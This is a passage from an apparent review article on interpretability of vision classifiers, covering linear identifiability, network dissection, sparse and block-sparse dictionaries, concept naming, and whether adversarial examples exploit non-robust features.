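| Bell curve instead of the assumed distribution | 99.6% |
| Distribution with fatter tails (Laplace) | 85.4% |

Recovery declined only slightly when random labels replaced up to 80% of the correct ones. The errors were spread evenly over the classes, so they made every label less reliable without favouring any wrong class.

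The low score for tight classes matters most for photographs. Reizinger and colleagues explain that when classes hardly overlap, coarse features already bring the loss close to its minimum, and the remaining training signal is too weak to refine them. The class of a clear dog photo is rarely in doubt, so the correct class probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and carry little information about how one dog differs from another. Neural collapse adds to this problem by shrinking the differences within each class.

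The second test used image datasets whose true variables are known. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to predict only the object's category, then measured how well a linear probe could predict other variables. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values, with a probe on the raw pixels for comparison.

| Collection | Variable | From pixels | From ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
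| dSprites | horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D | object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| MPI 3D real | horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| MPI 3D real | vertical position | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| smallNORB | camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The gains over raw pixels are large for most variables, but recovery is far from perfect on MPI 3D real, whose pictures come from a camera. Reizinger and colleagues also tested only variables without a circular structure. An angle that runs through a full circle may follow a curve in the latent space, as it did for the turning dog.

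For ordinary photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, in which people marked how each ImageNet picture differs from a typical one, for instance by being darker. Linear probes on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B could predict most of the 17 properties significantly better than chance. Brightness could also be predicted from the pixels or an untrained network, so training explains little of that result. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that these properties are probably not the true variables behind the pictures. Predicting a property better than chance is also a much weaker result than recovering a variable up to a linear map.

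### Enough dimensions, or too few

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) extends the theory to latent spaces of any width. It drops the requirement that the true variables lie on a sphere and assumes instead that the true class probabilities come from a softmax of weighted sums of those variables. Here n′ is the number of independent combinations of the variables on which the probabilities depend, and m is the width of the latent space.

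If m is at least n′, every network with the lowest possible loss has

h = Az + ν(z)

where A is a matrix and ν(z) is a part of the representation that the readout ignores. The first part is linear in the true variables. The second can be anything, because it does not affect the loss. ImageNet's 1,000 classes have at most 999 independent score differences, so n′ is at most 999. A ResNet-50 with 2,048 dimensions is therefore always wide enough, and at least 1,049 of its directions have no effect on the class probabilities. A ViT-B with 768 dimensions may or may not be wide enough, since nobody knows n′ for real photographs.

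If m is smaller than n′, the best representation is generally nonlinear. A linear map into too few dimensions loses at least one combination of the true variables, so pictures that differ only in that combination get identical probabilities. With a nonlinear encoder, the trade-off among the variables can differ from picture to picture.

To test this, Zhou and Klindt set n′ to 8, used 64 classes and trained encoders with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 output dimensions. Some encoders were linear and the others had three hidden layers of 128 units. They repeated each combination ten times with each of three distributions of the true variables, and measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the true ones. With 2, 4 or 6 dimensions, the nonlinear encoder was always more accurate. With 8 or 10, both types matched the true probabilities almost exactly.

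### When single units measure single variables

Even when the true variables can be recovered linearly, each unit can still measure a mixture of them. Zhou and Klindt proved that, under stricter conditions, each unit measures exactly one true variable. The true variables and the unit outputs must never be negative, and there must be as many units as variables. Within each class, the variables must vary independently and follow exponential distributions, in which small values are the most common. All classes must be equally common and equally unpredictable. Finally, training must produce the network with the lowest energy, which is the average squared size of the representation, among those with the lowest loss and the same total variance within classes.

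Two independent exponential variables, z₁ and z₂, each with a mean and variance of 1, show how these conditions work together. The average of z₁² is 2, and the average of z₁z₂ is 1. Each unit below has a variance of 1.

| Pair of units | Energy of each | Total | Can be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | 2 and 2 | 4 | no |
| (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 | 3 and 1 | 4 | yes |
| (2z₁ + z₂)/√5 and (z₁ + 2z₂)/√5 | 2.8 and 2.8 | 5.6 | no |

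The first two pairs use the same total energy, because a rotation leaves the total unchanged. Non-negativity rules out the second pair, whose second unit falls below zero whenever z₂ is larger than z₁. The third pair is allowed but uses more energy than necessary, so the unmixed pair is the allowed pair with the lowest energy.

In practice, the networks took a long time to learn these units. Zhou and Klindt trained networks with five variables, five ReLU units and 100 classes, and counted a run as successful if the correlation between its units and their matching variables averaged at least 0.90. Without weight decay, 3 of 10 runs succeeded within a million updates. With the strongest weight decay tested, all 10 succeeded, in a median of 133,500 updates.

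The conditions guarantee single-variable units, but not all of them are necessary. With strong weight decay, even units without ReLU reached an average correlation of 0.97. Rotating such units changes neither the loss nor the weight decay penalty, so the optimizer, a version of Adam, is a plausible cause of the high correlation, although the experiment did not isolate its effect. Other violations lowered the correlation much more. Randomly reversing the sign of the true variables 10% of the time reduced it from 0.99 to 0.77, and reversing the sign half the time reduced it to 0.05.

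Individual variables may also be recoverable when no unit matches them. Zhou and Klindt proved this for cases where only a few true variables are active at once and the classifier's compression keeps all such combinations distinct. A method that looks for the sparsest explanation can then recover the variables, even if the representation has fewer dimensions than there are variables. Sparse autoencoders rely on this idea.

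### Pictures alone cannot fix the axes

Both theorems rely on labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that without further assumptions, unlabelled data are not enough to learn a disentangled representation, in which each true variable changes only its own part of the representation.

If colour c and roundness r are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same is true of u and v. One model could draw the pictures from c and r, while another could start from u and v and rotate them back to c and r before drawing. Both would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two models. The theorem shows more generally that for any set of independent variables with smooth distributions, infinitely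 many other sets fit the data equally well, and each variable in those sets depends on all of the original ones.

Locatello and colleagues stress that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data may have a structure that a suitable method can exploit. They therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six settings each, 50 random starting points and seven image datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random starting point.

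Without labels, researchers could not reliably pick out the good models either. When Locatello and colleagues chose the best settings on one dataset and applied them to another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 59.3% of the time. More disentangled models also did not reliably need fewer labelled examples for a later task.

These results are compatible with linear identifiability. Labels supply information that the pictures lack, and in the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues this is enough to rule out curved distortions but not linear mixing. Locatello's theorem shows that further assumptions are necessary, and Zhou and Klindt add some, such as non-negativity and an energy penalty.

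### Where real data break the assumptions

Training on photographs violates several of these conditions. If a box hides half of a ball, many positions of the hidden half give the same picture, so the picture does not determine all the true variables. Some classes are rarer than others in most collections, although Zhou and Klindt note that this only adds a constant to each class score. The possible orientations of an object in three dimensions do not form the sphere that Reizinger and colleagues assume. Training also uses a limited number of pictures and stops before it reaches the lowest possible loss.

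Small violations of the assumptions did little harm in the artificial tests, but larger ones did more, and it is hard to tell which case applies to photographs. Zhou and Klindt think the largest open question is whether real data have a set of true sparse variables at all. If several descriptions of a photograph are equally good, there is no single set of variables to recover "up to a linear map".

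### The fractured representation hypothesis

A network may compute a variable in a disorderly way even if the variable can be read from the last layer. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network computes one concept in several disconnected pieces, each for a different context. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example when units that change hair colour in a picture also change the leaves in the background.

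Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single image. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so researchers can display any hidden unit's output as an image. One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved pictures without a fixed target. The researchers then trained another network with SGD to draw the same skull. The two networks had the same output, but the evolved one built it from largely separate, reusable parts, while the SGD network's hidden units were disorganised. Changing individual weights also varied the underlying concepts much more cleanly in the evolved network.

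Linear identifiability does not exclude this, because it concerns what the last representation contains, not how earlier layers compute it. A classifier could measure muzzle length with one set of units for terriers and another for huskies, and the last layer could add the two results along one direction. A probe would then find a single variable. The split might appear only when the classifier was given an unfamiliar breed, or when someone altered one set of units. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes a similar point by distinguishing representations that give the same outputs on observed data but respond differently to interventions.

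Kumar and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and do not claim every network trained with SGD is fractured. Drawing one image is also very different from classifying a million photographs, where each concept appears in many contexts and reusing parts may help a network more.

### Do separately trained networks find the same variables?

The argument behind linear identifiability also applies to two networks. If they give the same class probabilities to every picture, then

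(w_a − w_b)·h = (w′_a − w′_b)·h′

where w′ and h′ belong to the second network. The parts of their representations that affect the probabilities must therefore be linear mixtures of each other, whether or not any true variables exist. As Reizinger and colleagues note, Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved a result of this kind in 2020 and found supporting evidence in pairs of models trained on different datasets. Later work found similar agreement when the training conditions varied widely.

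In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, a broader claim that different networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that linear identifiability could explain this convergence, since if two networks both recover the true variables, their representations must also agree.

Both arguments have weak points. Real networks do not give identical probabilities, especially on new pictures, and the readout ignores part of a wide latent space, so networks can differ there without changing their outputs. The two skull networks have identical outputs but different internal structures. The clusters that Nguyen and Kornblith found within natural categories also often changed with the random starting point. Networks that agree up to a linear map can share information even when no unit in one matches a unit in the other.

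Zhou and Klindt therefore compared single units across four vision networks (VGG-19, ResNet-50, ViT-B and a small DINOv2), using the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. For every unit, they recorded an automatic interpretability score and its highest correlation with any unit in another network. More interpretable units tended to have closer counterparts in all twelve comparisons. Three language models showed the same pattern more weakly. Recordings from two macaques gave correlations of only 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant.

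This fits the prediction that units which isolate a true variable should reappear in other networks. A simpler explanation may be that networks trained on similar pictures share easily recognised patterns without having recovered the variables that generated the pictures.

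## How many of the learned variables people can name

A learned variable is nameable if people can predict its values from a short verbal description. Without a complete list of a classifier's variables, nobody can say what share of them are nameable. Researchers instead choose a set of units or directions, name the ones they can, and check how well the names fit. In a single layer of AlexNet, the share of units that were nameable ranged from 4% to 76%, depending on the test and the training images.

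### Matching units to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the parts of a picture that activate a unit with regions that already had labels. Their collection of pictures covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. A convolutional unit's outputs across the picture form a coarse map. The program enlarges this map to the size of the picture and highlights the positions where the output is among the unit's highest 0.5% over the whole collection. For each concept, it then calculates

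IoU = (area inside both the highlight and the label) / (area inside either one)

where IoU stands for intersection over union. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

This threshold is loose for rare concepts. If the highlight and the label each cover 0.5% of all positions, a score of 0.04 requires only 7.7% of the highlighted area to fall on the label, although that is about 15 times what chance would give. For common concepts, the threshold can be impossible to pass. If the highlight covers 0.5% of all positions and the concept covers 12.5%, the score cannot exceed 0.5/12.5 = 0.04, even when every highlighted position lies on the concept.

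Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a similar procedure to a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer, three layers before the class scores, matched 93 concepts (51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours). Each unit gets only one name, so at least 93 units (18%) matched a concept, and the true share is higher because several concepts matched more than one unit.

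Some of these names do not appear among the training labels. The scene classes included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane", yet one unit responded mainly to airplanes. A threshold on this unit alone separated ImageNet's airliners and warplanes from its other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

To check the automatic names, the 2017 team showed people the image patches that most strongly activated each unit in an AlexNet trained on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, people agreed with a description written by other people for 194 of the 256 units, or 76%. They accepted the automatic name for 71% of those units, so about 54% of the layer's units had an acceptable automatic name, compared with 22% in the first layer. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), which also relied on human raters, found that around 60% of the units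 in each layer had a recognisable common theme.

Widening a layer can give a network more nameable units without making it more accurate. When Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, the units matched many more concepts, but accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that either AlexNet cannot separate any more concepts or more concepts would not help with the task.

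### What rotation does to the names

Rotating a representation can reduce the number of concepts that match its axes, even though the rotated version can support the same class scores, as the previous section showed. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 outputs of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and matched the new axes to concepts. The number of different concepts fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If names were equally easy to find in every direction, rotating the axes would have changed which concepts matched but not how many.

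Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, then checked that a network can learn from the rotated version. They froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones with and without the rotation. Accuracy was 51.7% with it and 51.9% without it. The task therefore did not require concepts to line up with individual units, but training had lined some of them up anyway.

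The details of training affect how closely individual units match concepts people can name. Batch normalization, for example, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of concepts that matched a unit. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it lets the axes of the latent space rotate more easily during training.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

A unit can respond to things other than the concept that matches it best. In GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier also known as InceptionV1, Zhou and colleagues found one unit that responded to both horses and dogs, and another that responded to jets and white ellipsoids. Horses and dogs have an obvious common name, but jets and white ellipsoids need a more awkward description. Some units respond to things with no apparent common theme. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023)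 describes a unit activated most strongly by images of cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees.

Researchers call such units polysemantic because they have several meanings. One possible explanation is superposition, in which each unit takes part in several variables. Many units can also match the same concept. Freiesleben notes that up to 37 units in a ResNet matched "airplane", while only about a quarter of the concepts in the collection matched any unit. Listing a network's units is therefore a poor way to list its variables.

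### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for directions instead of naming the existing units. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each representation h from a few entries in a large dictionary. Its objective is to minimise

‖h − zD‖²

averaged over many representations. Each row of D is a direction, and z lists how much of each direction to use. At most k entries of z can differ from zero, and in the usual version none can be negative. A picture of a bird on a wire might, for example, activate one direction for feathers and another for thin lines, while thousands of others stay at zero. People then look at the pictures that activate each direction and try to name it.

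Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 directions for DINOv2. Every direction had to be a weighted average of representations the network had produced, which makes the dictionary more stable. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so 32,000 is not a count of DINOv2's variables or of the names people have for them. Fel and colleagues call each direction a concept and say it can be interpreted as a linear probe, but a probe may measure something people have no word for.

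They then checked which directions a linear readout relies on for different tasks. The readout used more of the dictionary to classify ImageNet pictures than to outline objects or estimate depth. The directions important for outlining followed the edges of objects. Those for depth responded to perspective lines, shadows, and changes in texture or blur, which people also use as cues. Hundreds of other directions were active only on the register tokens, which are extra lists of numbers that the network processes alongside the image patches. These directions encoded properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style.

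Classification also showed how people can misname a direction. For each ImageNet class, two directions tended to dominate. For rabbits, one was active on the rabbit, and the other was active everywhere else, but only in pictures that contained a rabbit. Someone who looked only at the highlighted regions might name the second direction "grass" or "background" and wrongly expect it to respond to an empty lawn.

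The DINO networks learn without class labels, so their dictionaries may not describe a classifier trained on labels. Zhou and colleagues found that the training task strongly affected which units they could name. AlexNets trained without labels had many texture units but few object units, and one trained to colour grey pictures had almost no units for colours. These networks were much older than DINOv2, but the findings show that names from one network can't simply be transferred to another. The method can still be used on other networks, since it needs only a set of representations. The DINOv2 dictionary also applies to any classifier made by fitting a linear readout to DINOv2, because that classifier uses the same representation.

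### Blocks of directions

A sparse autoencoder assigns each concept a single direction, which does not suit a variable that follows a curve, such as the angle of the turning dog described earlier. To capture such shapes, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced block-sparse featurizers, which group directions into small blocks that switch on and off together. The representation becomes

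h ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

where D_g contains the directions of block g and z_g is a short list of coordinates within it. In two of the three versions, only the k blocks with the longest lists z_g contribute. The length of z_g measures how strongly a concept is present, and its direction shows which variety of the concept it is.

The team first tested the method on artificial data made by adding points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The best-matching block recovered between 93% and 97% of each shape's variation on average, compared with 53% for a sparse autoencoder. The data fitted the block method's assumptions by design, so the advantage on real networks could be smaller.

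A comparison on DINOv3 measured how many bits each method needs to describe a representation. Much of the saving from grouping directions into blocks comes from listing which entries are active. Choosing 8 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 89 bits. If each block has four directions, choosing the same number of directions separately means picking 32 out of 32,768, which takes about 362 bits. Larger blocks also leave less of the representation unexplained, but they need more coordinates. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions.

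The researchers also measured how many dimensions each block effectively uses, using a quantity called the stable rank. To calculate it, they average the squared coordinates along each of several perpendicular directions, add up the averages, and divide the total by the largest one. If the averages are 4, 2 and 2, the stable rank is 8/4 = 2. Even when a block had room for 16 dimensions, the average stable rank in DINOv3 stayed at about three. In an accompanying article, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most visual concepts in these models take two to four dimensions. However, a method that looks for blocks could also combine two variables that often occur together, so a three-dimensional block may represent more than one concept.

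In an unusually direct test of whether blocks can be named, the researchers rendered twelve computer models of objects, including a rabbit and a teapot, while moving the sun around them, and searched for blocks that changed with the lighting. For all twelve objects, one block tracked how much sunlight reached the object and another tracked the amount of shadow. For the sunlight block, the length of z_g followed the true brightness as the sun moved, at every height they tested. Because the researchers searched for the blocks that fitted best, this result shows that nameable blocks exist but not how common they are.

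### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The same variable can look like one concept or many, depending on the method. A well-known example comes from InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. As Fel, Kowal and Byun recount, Cammarata and colleagues showed in 2020 that a small group of units in its early layers detect curves, each at a particular orientation. These units left gaps between orientations. In 2024 Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find directions for the missing orientations, so the list of curve detectors grew.

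Fel and colleagues then trained a block-sparse featurizer on the same network. A single block responded to curves at every orientation, and rotating a curve through a full circle traced a closed loop inside the block. The separate units and directions had each covered one section of this loop.

The loop is more complicated than a circle. If θ is the orientation of the curve, the block contains three main patterns, called harmonics, each of which takes two dimensions:

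- (cos θ, sin θ), which repeats every 360° and accounts for 59% of the block's variance
- (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), which repeats every 180° and accounts for 18%
- (cos 3θ, sin 3θ), which repeats every 120° and accounts for 12%

The second harmonic is the same for a curve and for that curve turned upside down. This explains an older observation that some curve units respond equally to both.

A simple sum shows how the harmonics can also produce a unit that responds to a narrow range of orientations:

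| θ | cos θ | cos 2θ | cos 3θ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| 90° | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A ReLU unit tuned to 0° would respond to anything within 90° of it if it used only the first harmonic, but with all three harmonics it responds almost only within 45°. Different weights on the same six dimensions are enough to tune a unit to another orientation.

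This example also shows why counting names is difficult. The word "orientation" describes the whole loop, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the loop's three main harmonics occupy six dimensions. The block's stable rank is about 3.4 if the first harmonic's variance is split evenly between its two dimensions. Counting units would give a family of curve detectors, and counting sparse autoencoder directions would give even more.

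### Testing whether the names predict responses

A name based on the images that activate a unit most strongly may not predict its response to other images of the same thing. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined responses to all 721,536 ImageNet pictures that AlexNet had classified correctly. For one unit, 59 of the 60 strongest responses were to Monarch butterflies, which suggests the name "Monarch butterfly". The unit responded more weakly to the other 1,182 of the 1,241 Monarch butterflies in the set, including 72 that produced no response.

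Gale and colleagues also set a threshold that best separated butterflies from everything else, and found that more than 99% of the pictures above it were false alarms. Much of this is because butterflies are rare in the collection. If a unit responded to 94% of the butterflies and only 12% of the other pictures, it would still produce about 74 false alarms for every butterfly. The unit carries a lot of information about butterflies, but "Monarch butterfly" is a poor description of when it responds.

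In a separate experiment, the team tested whether people could recognise what activates a unit. A program generated 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units, adjusting each image to make the unit's output as high as possible while keeping the image realistic. For each unit, five or six people said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | Names that matched the photograph with the strongest response |
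|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 22% | 4.3% | 34% |
| First fully connected layer | 21% | 3.1% | 23% |
| Output, one unit per class | 71% | 59.3% | 95% |

The last column covers only the units in the middle column that people named consistently.

The output units are a useful check on the test, because training gave each of them a known class. Only 59% passed, so the test misses many units that do have a name. Participants also had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, whereas Network Dissection included such descriptions in its 76% and used real image patches. The low figures therefore show that few hidden units in AlexNet stand for recognisable objects, but the others may still have a pattern that people could describe.

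Deeper networks may contain units for more concepts without any one unit's name becoming more reliable. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit generally rose with depth, from AlexNet through GoogLeNet, VGG and DenseNet to ResNet. However, Gale and colleagues examined the best "bus" units that Network Dissection had found in GoogLeNet and VGG-16, and judged them no more selective than the units in AlexNet. Buses did not make up 75% of the 60 strongest responses for any of these units, so none met the standard that earlier researchers had used for an object detector.

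### How much a dictionary leaves out

Dictionaries also leave part of each representation unexplained. To find out how much such a loss matters, Fel and colleagues gradually rounded off DINOv3's representations and passed them to linear probes they had already fitted. Classifying images and outlining objects hardly got worse until more than about 20% of the variation was gone. Estimating depth was more sensitive and needed about 90% of the variation to keep 95% of its accuracy.

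By this standard, a dictionary that explains 80% of DINOv3's variation may be good enough to study classification. But a dictionary might omit a rare variable entirely, whereas rounding spreads its error across the whole representation. Such an omission could ruin accuracy on a few classes while hardly changing the average.

Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make the learned variables easier to name. More directions, larger blocks and more active blocks all improved the reconstruction of DINOv3. But an ordinary set of perpendicular axes would reconstruct everything, even if nobody could describe any of them. Fel and colleagues therefore compare their methods by description length rather than by reconstruction alone.

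### Does the network have the concept?

Even an accurate name may describe information that an observer can read from a network but that the network does not use. Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Network Dissection tests only the first condition. A probe can find information that meets the first condition but not the second, as in the toy network in an earlier section, which held information about indoor and outdoor settings that had no effect on its decision.

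Bau and colleagues tested the second condition by switching off units in their scene classifier. The four units most important for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important units, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 units left in the layer, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy. Results for the other scenes were similar. Bau and colleagues conclude that the match between units and objects is not a coincidence, and that the network breaks each scene down into simpler parts.

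Freiesleben is less convinced. In an earlier removal study, accuracy on individual classes fell by only about 8% on average, which he considers too little to show that single units represent concepts. The later results are much stronger, but they do not fully answer his objection, because the researchers chose the 20 units by how much damage their removal caused. This shows that the units are important for recognising ski resorts. To establish that the "snow" unit contributes information about snow, the researchers would also have to show that removing it affects decisions involving snow but not other decisions.

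Bau and colleagues came closer to such a test in a network that generates pictures of churches. They removed the 20 units that best matched trees, and the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed as they were, and the network filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. A generator makes this test easier because people can see from the pictures what has disappeared.

Räz (2023) points out in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that many different concepts can fit the same set of pictures. A person may see an airplane where the network responds to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the two descriptions would fit nearly all the same photographs. Switching off the unit would make the network worse at recognizing airfields in either case, so removal alone cannot show which description is right. Network Dissection also matches units only to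 concepts on a fixed list, so its best match can be wrong if the right description is missing.

The same problem affects testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that starts from the concept. It fits a probe to examples chosen by a person, then measures how moving along the probe's direction changes the class scores. Researchers used it to show that one classifier relied on red to recognise fire engines. But Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange objects among the examples, a direction labelled "basketball" may measure orange instead. Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial pictures in which researchers can vary one property at a time, as in the lighting test on DINOv3.

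Retraining experiments suggest that this worry is justified. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an AlexNet from ImageNet objects to scenes, the names given to 117 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer changed. One unit's name changed from white dogs to waterfalls. Of the 117, 47 kept responding to a similar shape, 31 to a similar texture and 18 to a similar colour, but only 13 to a similar kind of object. At least some of the original object names may have stood for simpler visual patterns.

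Despite these objections, neither philosopher denies that networks can learn human concepts. Räz thinks the evidence shows that networks learn some relations between concepts, for example that cats and dogs both have fur, and he counts these relations as part of a concept's meaning. Freiesleben thinks that networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts but spread them over many units. In support, he cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos in which discouraging units from specialising in particular classes sometimes made a network more accurate.

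Freiesleben summarises a more sceptical position from Boge, who argues that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which stand in for a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. On this view, an airplane unit could help a classifier recognise a hangar even if nothing in the network connected airplanes with flying.

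## Predictive variables that people had not noticed or cannot see

People may have no name for a learned variable because they perceive it but lack a word for it, because nobody has looked for it, or because they cannot perceive it.

According to *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, people easily tell men's faces from women's but find the distinction hard to put into words. They combine cues such as the distances between points on the face and the contrast between the lips and the surrounding skin, and each cue is unreliable alone. A classifier that computed the same combination would have learned a variable that people use but cannot briefly describe.

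### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

An adversarial example is a picture changed very slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. People usually see no difference. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes can act on variables that predict the class but that people cannot perceive. Researchers have often treated the resulting mistakes as defects of the network.

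"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the most damaging small change to every picture.

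A feature can be very useful without being robust. Suppose pictures of dogs and cats have 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Half of the pixels, scattered in a fixed pattern, are on average 0.01 brighter in dog pictures than in cat pictures, and the other half are 0.01 darker. Each pixel also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single pixel identifies the animal with only 51% accuracy, but if the variations are independent, subtracting the total of the second half from the total of the first identifies it with more than 99% accuracy. No person could see the pattern, because the random variation is twenty times as large. But changing each pixel by 0.01 toward its cat average gives an average dog picture the same result as an average cat picture, and the average of y·f(x) falls from 0.93 to −0.93.

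To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They picked a target class for each training picture, adjusted the pixels slightly until the network chose that class, and relabelled the picture to match. The total change had a length of at most 0.5, according to *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which is less than 0.01 per value if spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values. The researchers then trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on normal pictures with their true labels. They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet.

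| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal pictures from reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result is more surprising under the fixed rule, which might label every altered dog "horse". A network that learned from what people see in these pictures would label normal dogs as horses and get almost every test picture wrong. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

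In another version of the experiment, the researchers adjusted the pixels of a randomly chosen picture until its last representation nearly matched that of a different picture, then gave it the second picture's label. When they used an ordinary network's representation, the result still tended to look like the starting picture, but a new network trained on such pictures classified unaltered pictures well. Two pictures can therefore be close together in a latent space without looking alike to people.

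Shared features may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule pictures. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often a normally trained network of that architecture was fooled by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50.

### Objections and replies

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the altered pictures might contain faint traces of visible features. Pushing a picture towards "frog" could make it slightly more frog-like in ways people would recognise if the change were larger. A new network could learn from these traces when the targets are random, because nothing else visible is related to the labels. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target pictures using only ten features known to be robust, and it reached 23.5% accuracy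 on normal pictures, so part of the 63.3% may come from visible features. With the fixed rule, the same test gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had included the fixed rule largely because it makes visible features point to the wrong class.

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. He altered pictures to fool one network while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still recognised them. These pictures fooled a newly trained network 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for pictures made in the standard way. A network trained on them with labels set by the fixed rule got 2.8% of normal pictures right and gave 70.8% of them the label the rule would assign.

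Visible features can also produce fragile networks. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to tell almost black pictures from almost white ones, with some random noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve this task even if an opponent changes every pixel by 0.9. The trained network also fitted the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost all test pictures. Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also come from such defects. They claim that fixing the defects would not eliminate adversarial examples, because some rely on useful features.

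Another objection is that non-robust features should not be called useful, because they are tied to one way of training and capture little about the objects themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reaches this conclusion by testing two sets of pictures, one containing robust features and the other non-robust ones, with four training methods. One method used labels. The other three learned representations without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture, and the researchers then fitted a linear readout. On CIFAR-10, the robust pictures kept at least 79% of the accuracy of normal pictures with every method, but the non-robust pictures kept only 31% with the worst one. Non-robust features still predict labels, which is all a classifier is trained to do.

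Superposition could explain adversarial examples without any individual variable being strange. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can change one variable by making small changes to many others that interfere with it. With 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has an average size of about 0.035. Suppose an attacker shifts 1,000 variables by 0.02 each, choosing the signs so that all the interference adds up. The total is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.035 = 0.7, which passes the threshold of 0.5 used earlier and switches on a variable that should be 0. With random signs, the effects would largely cancel, leaving about 0.03.

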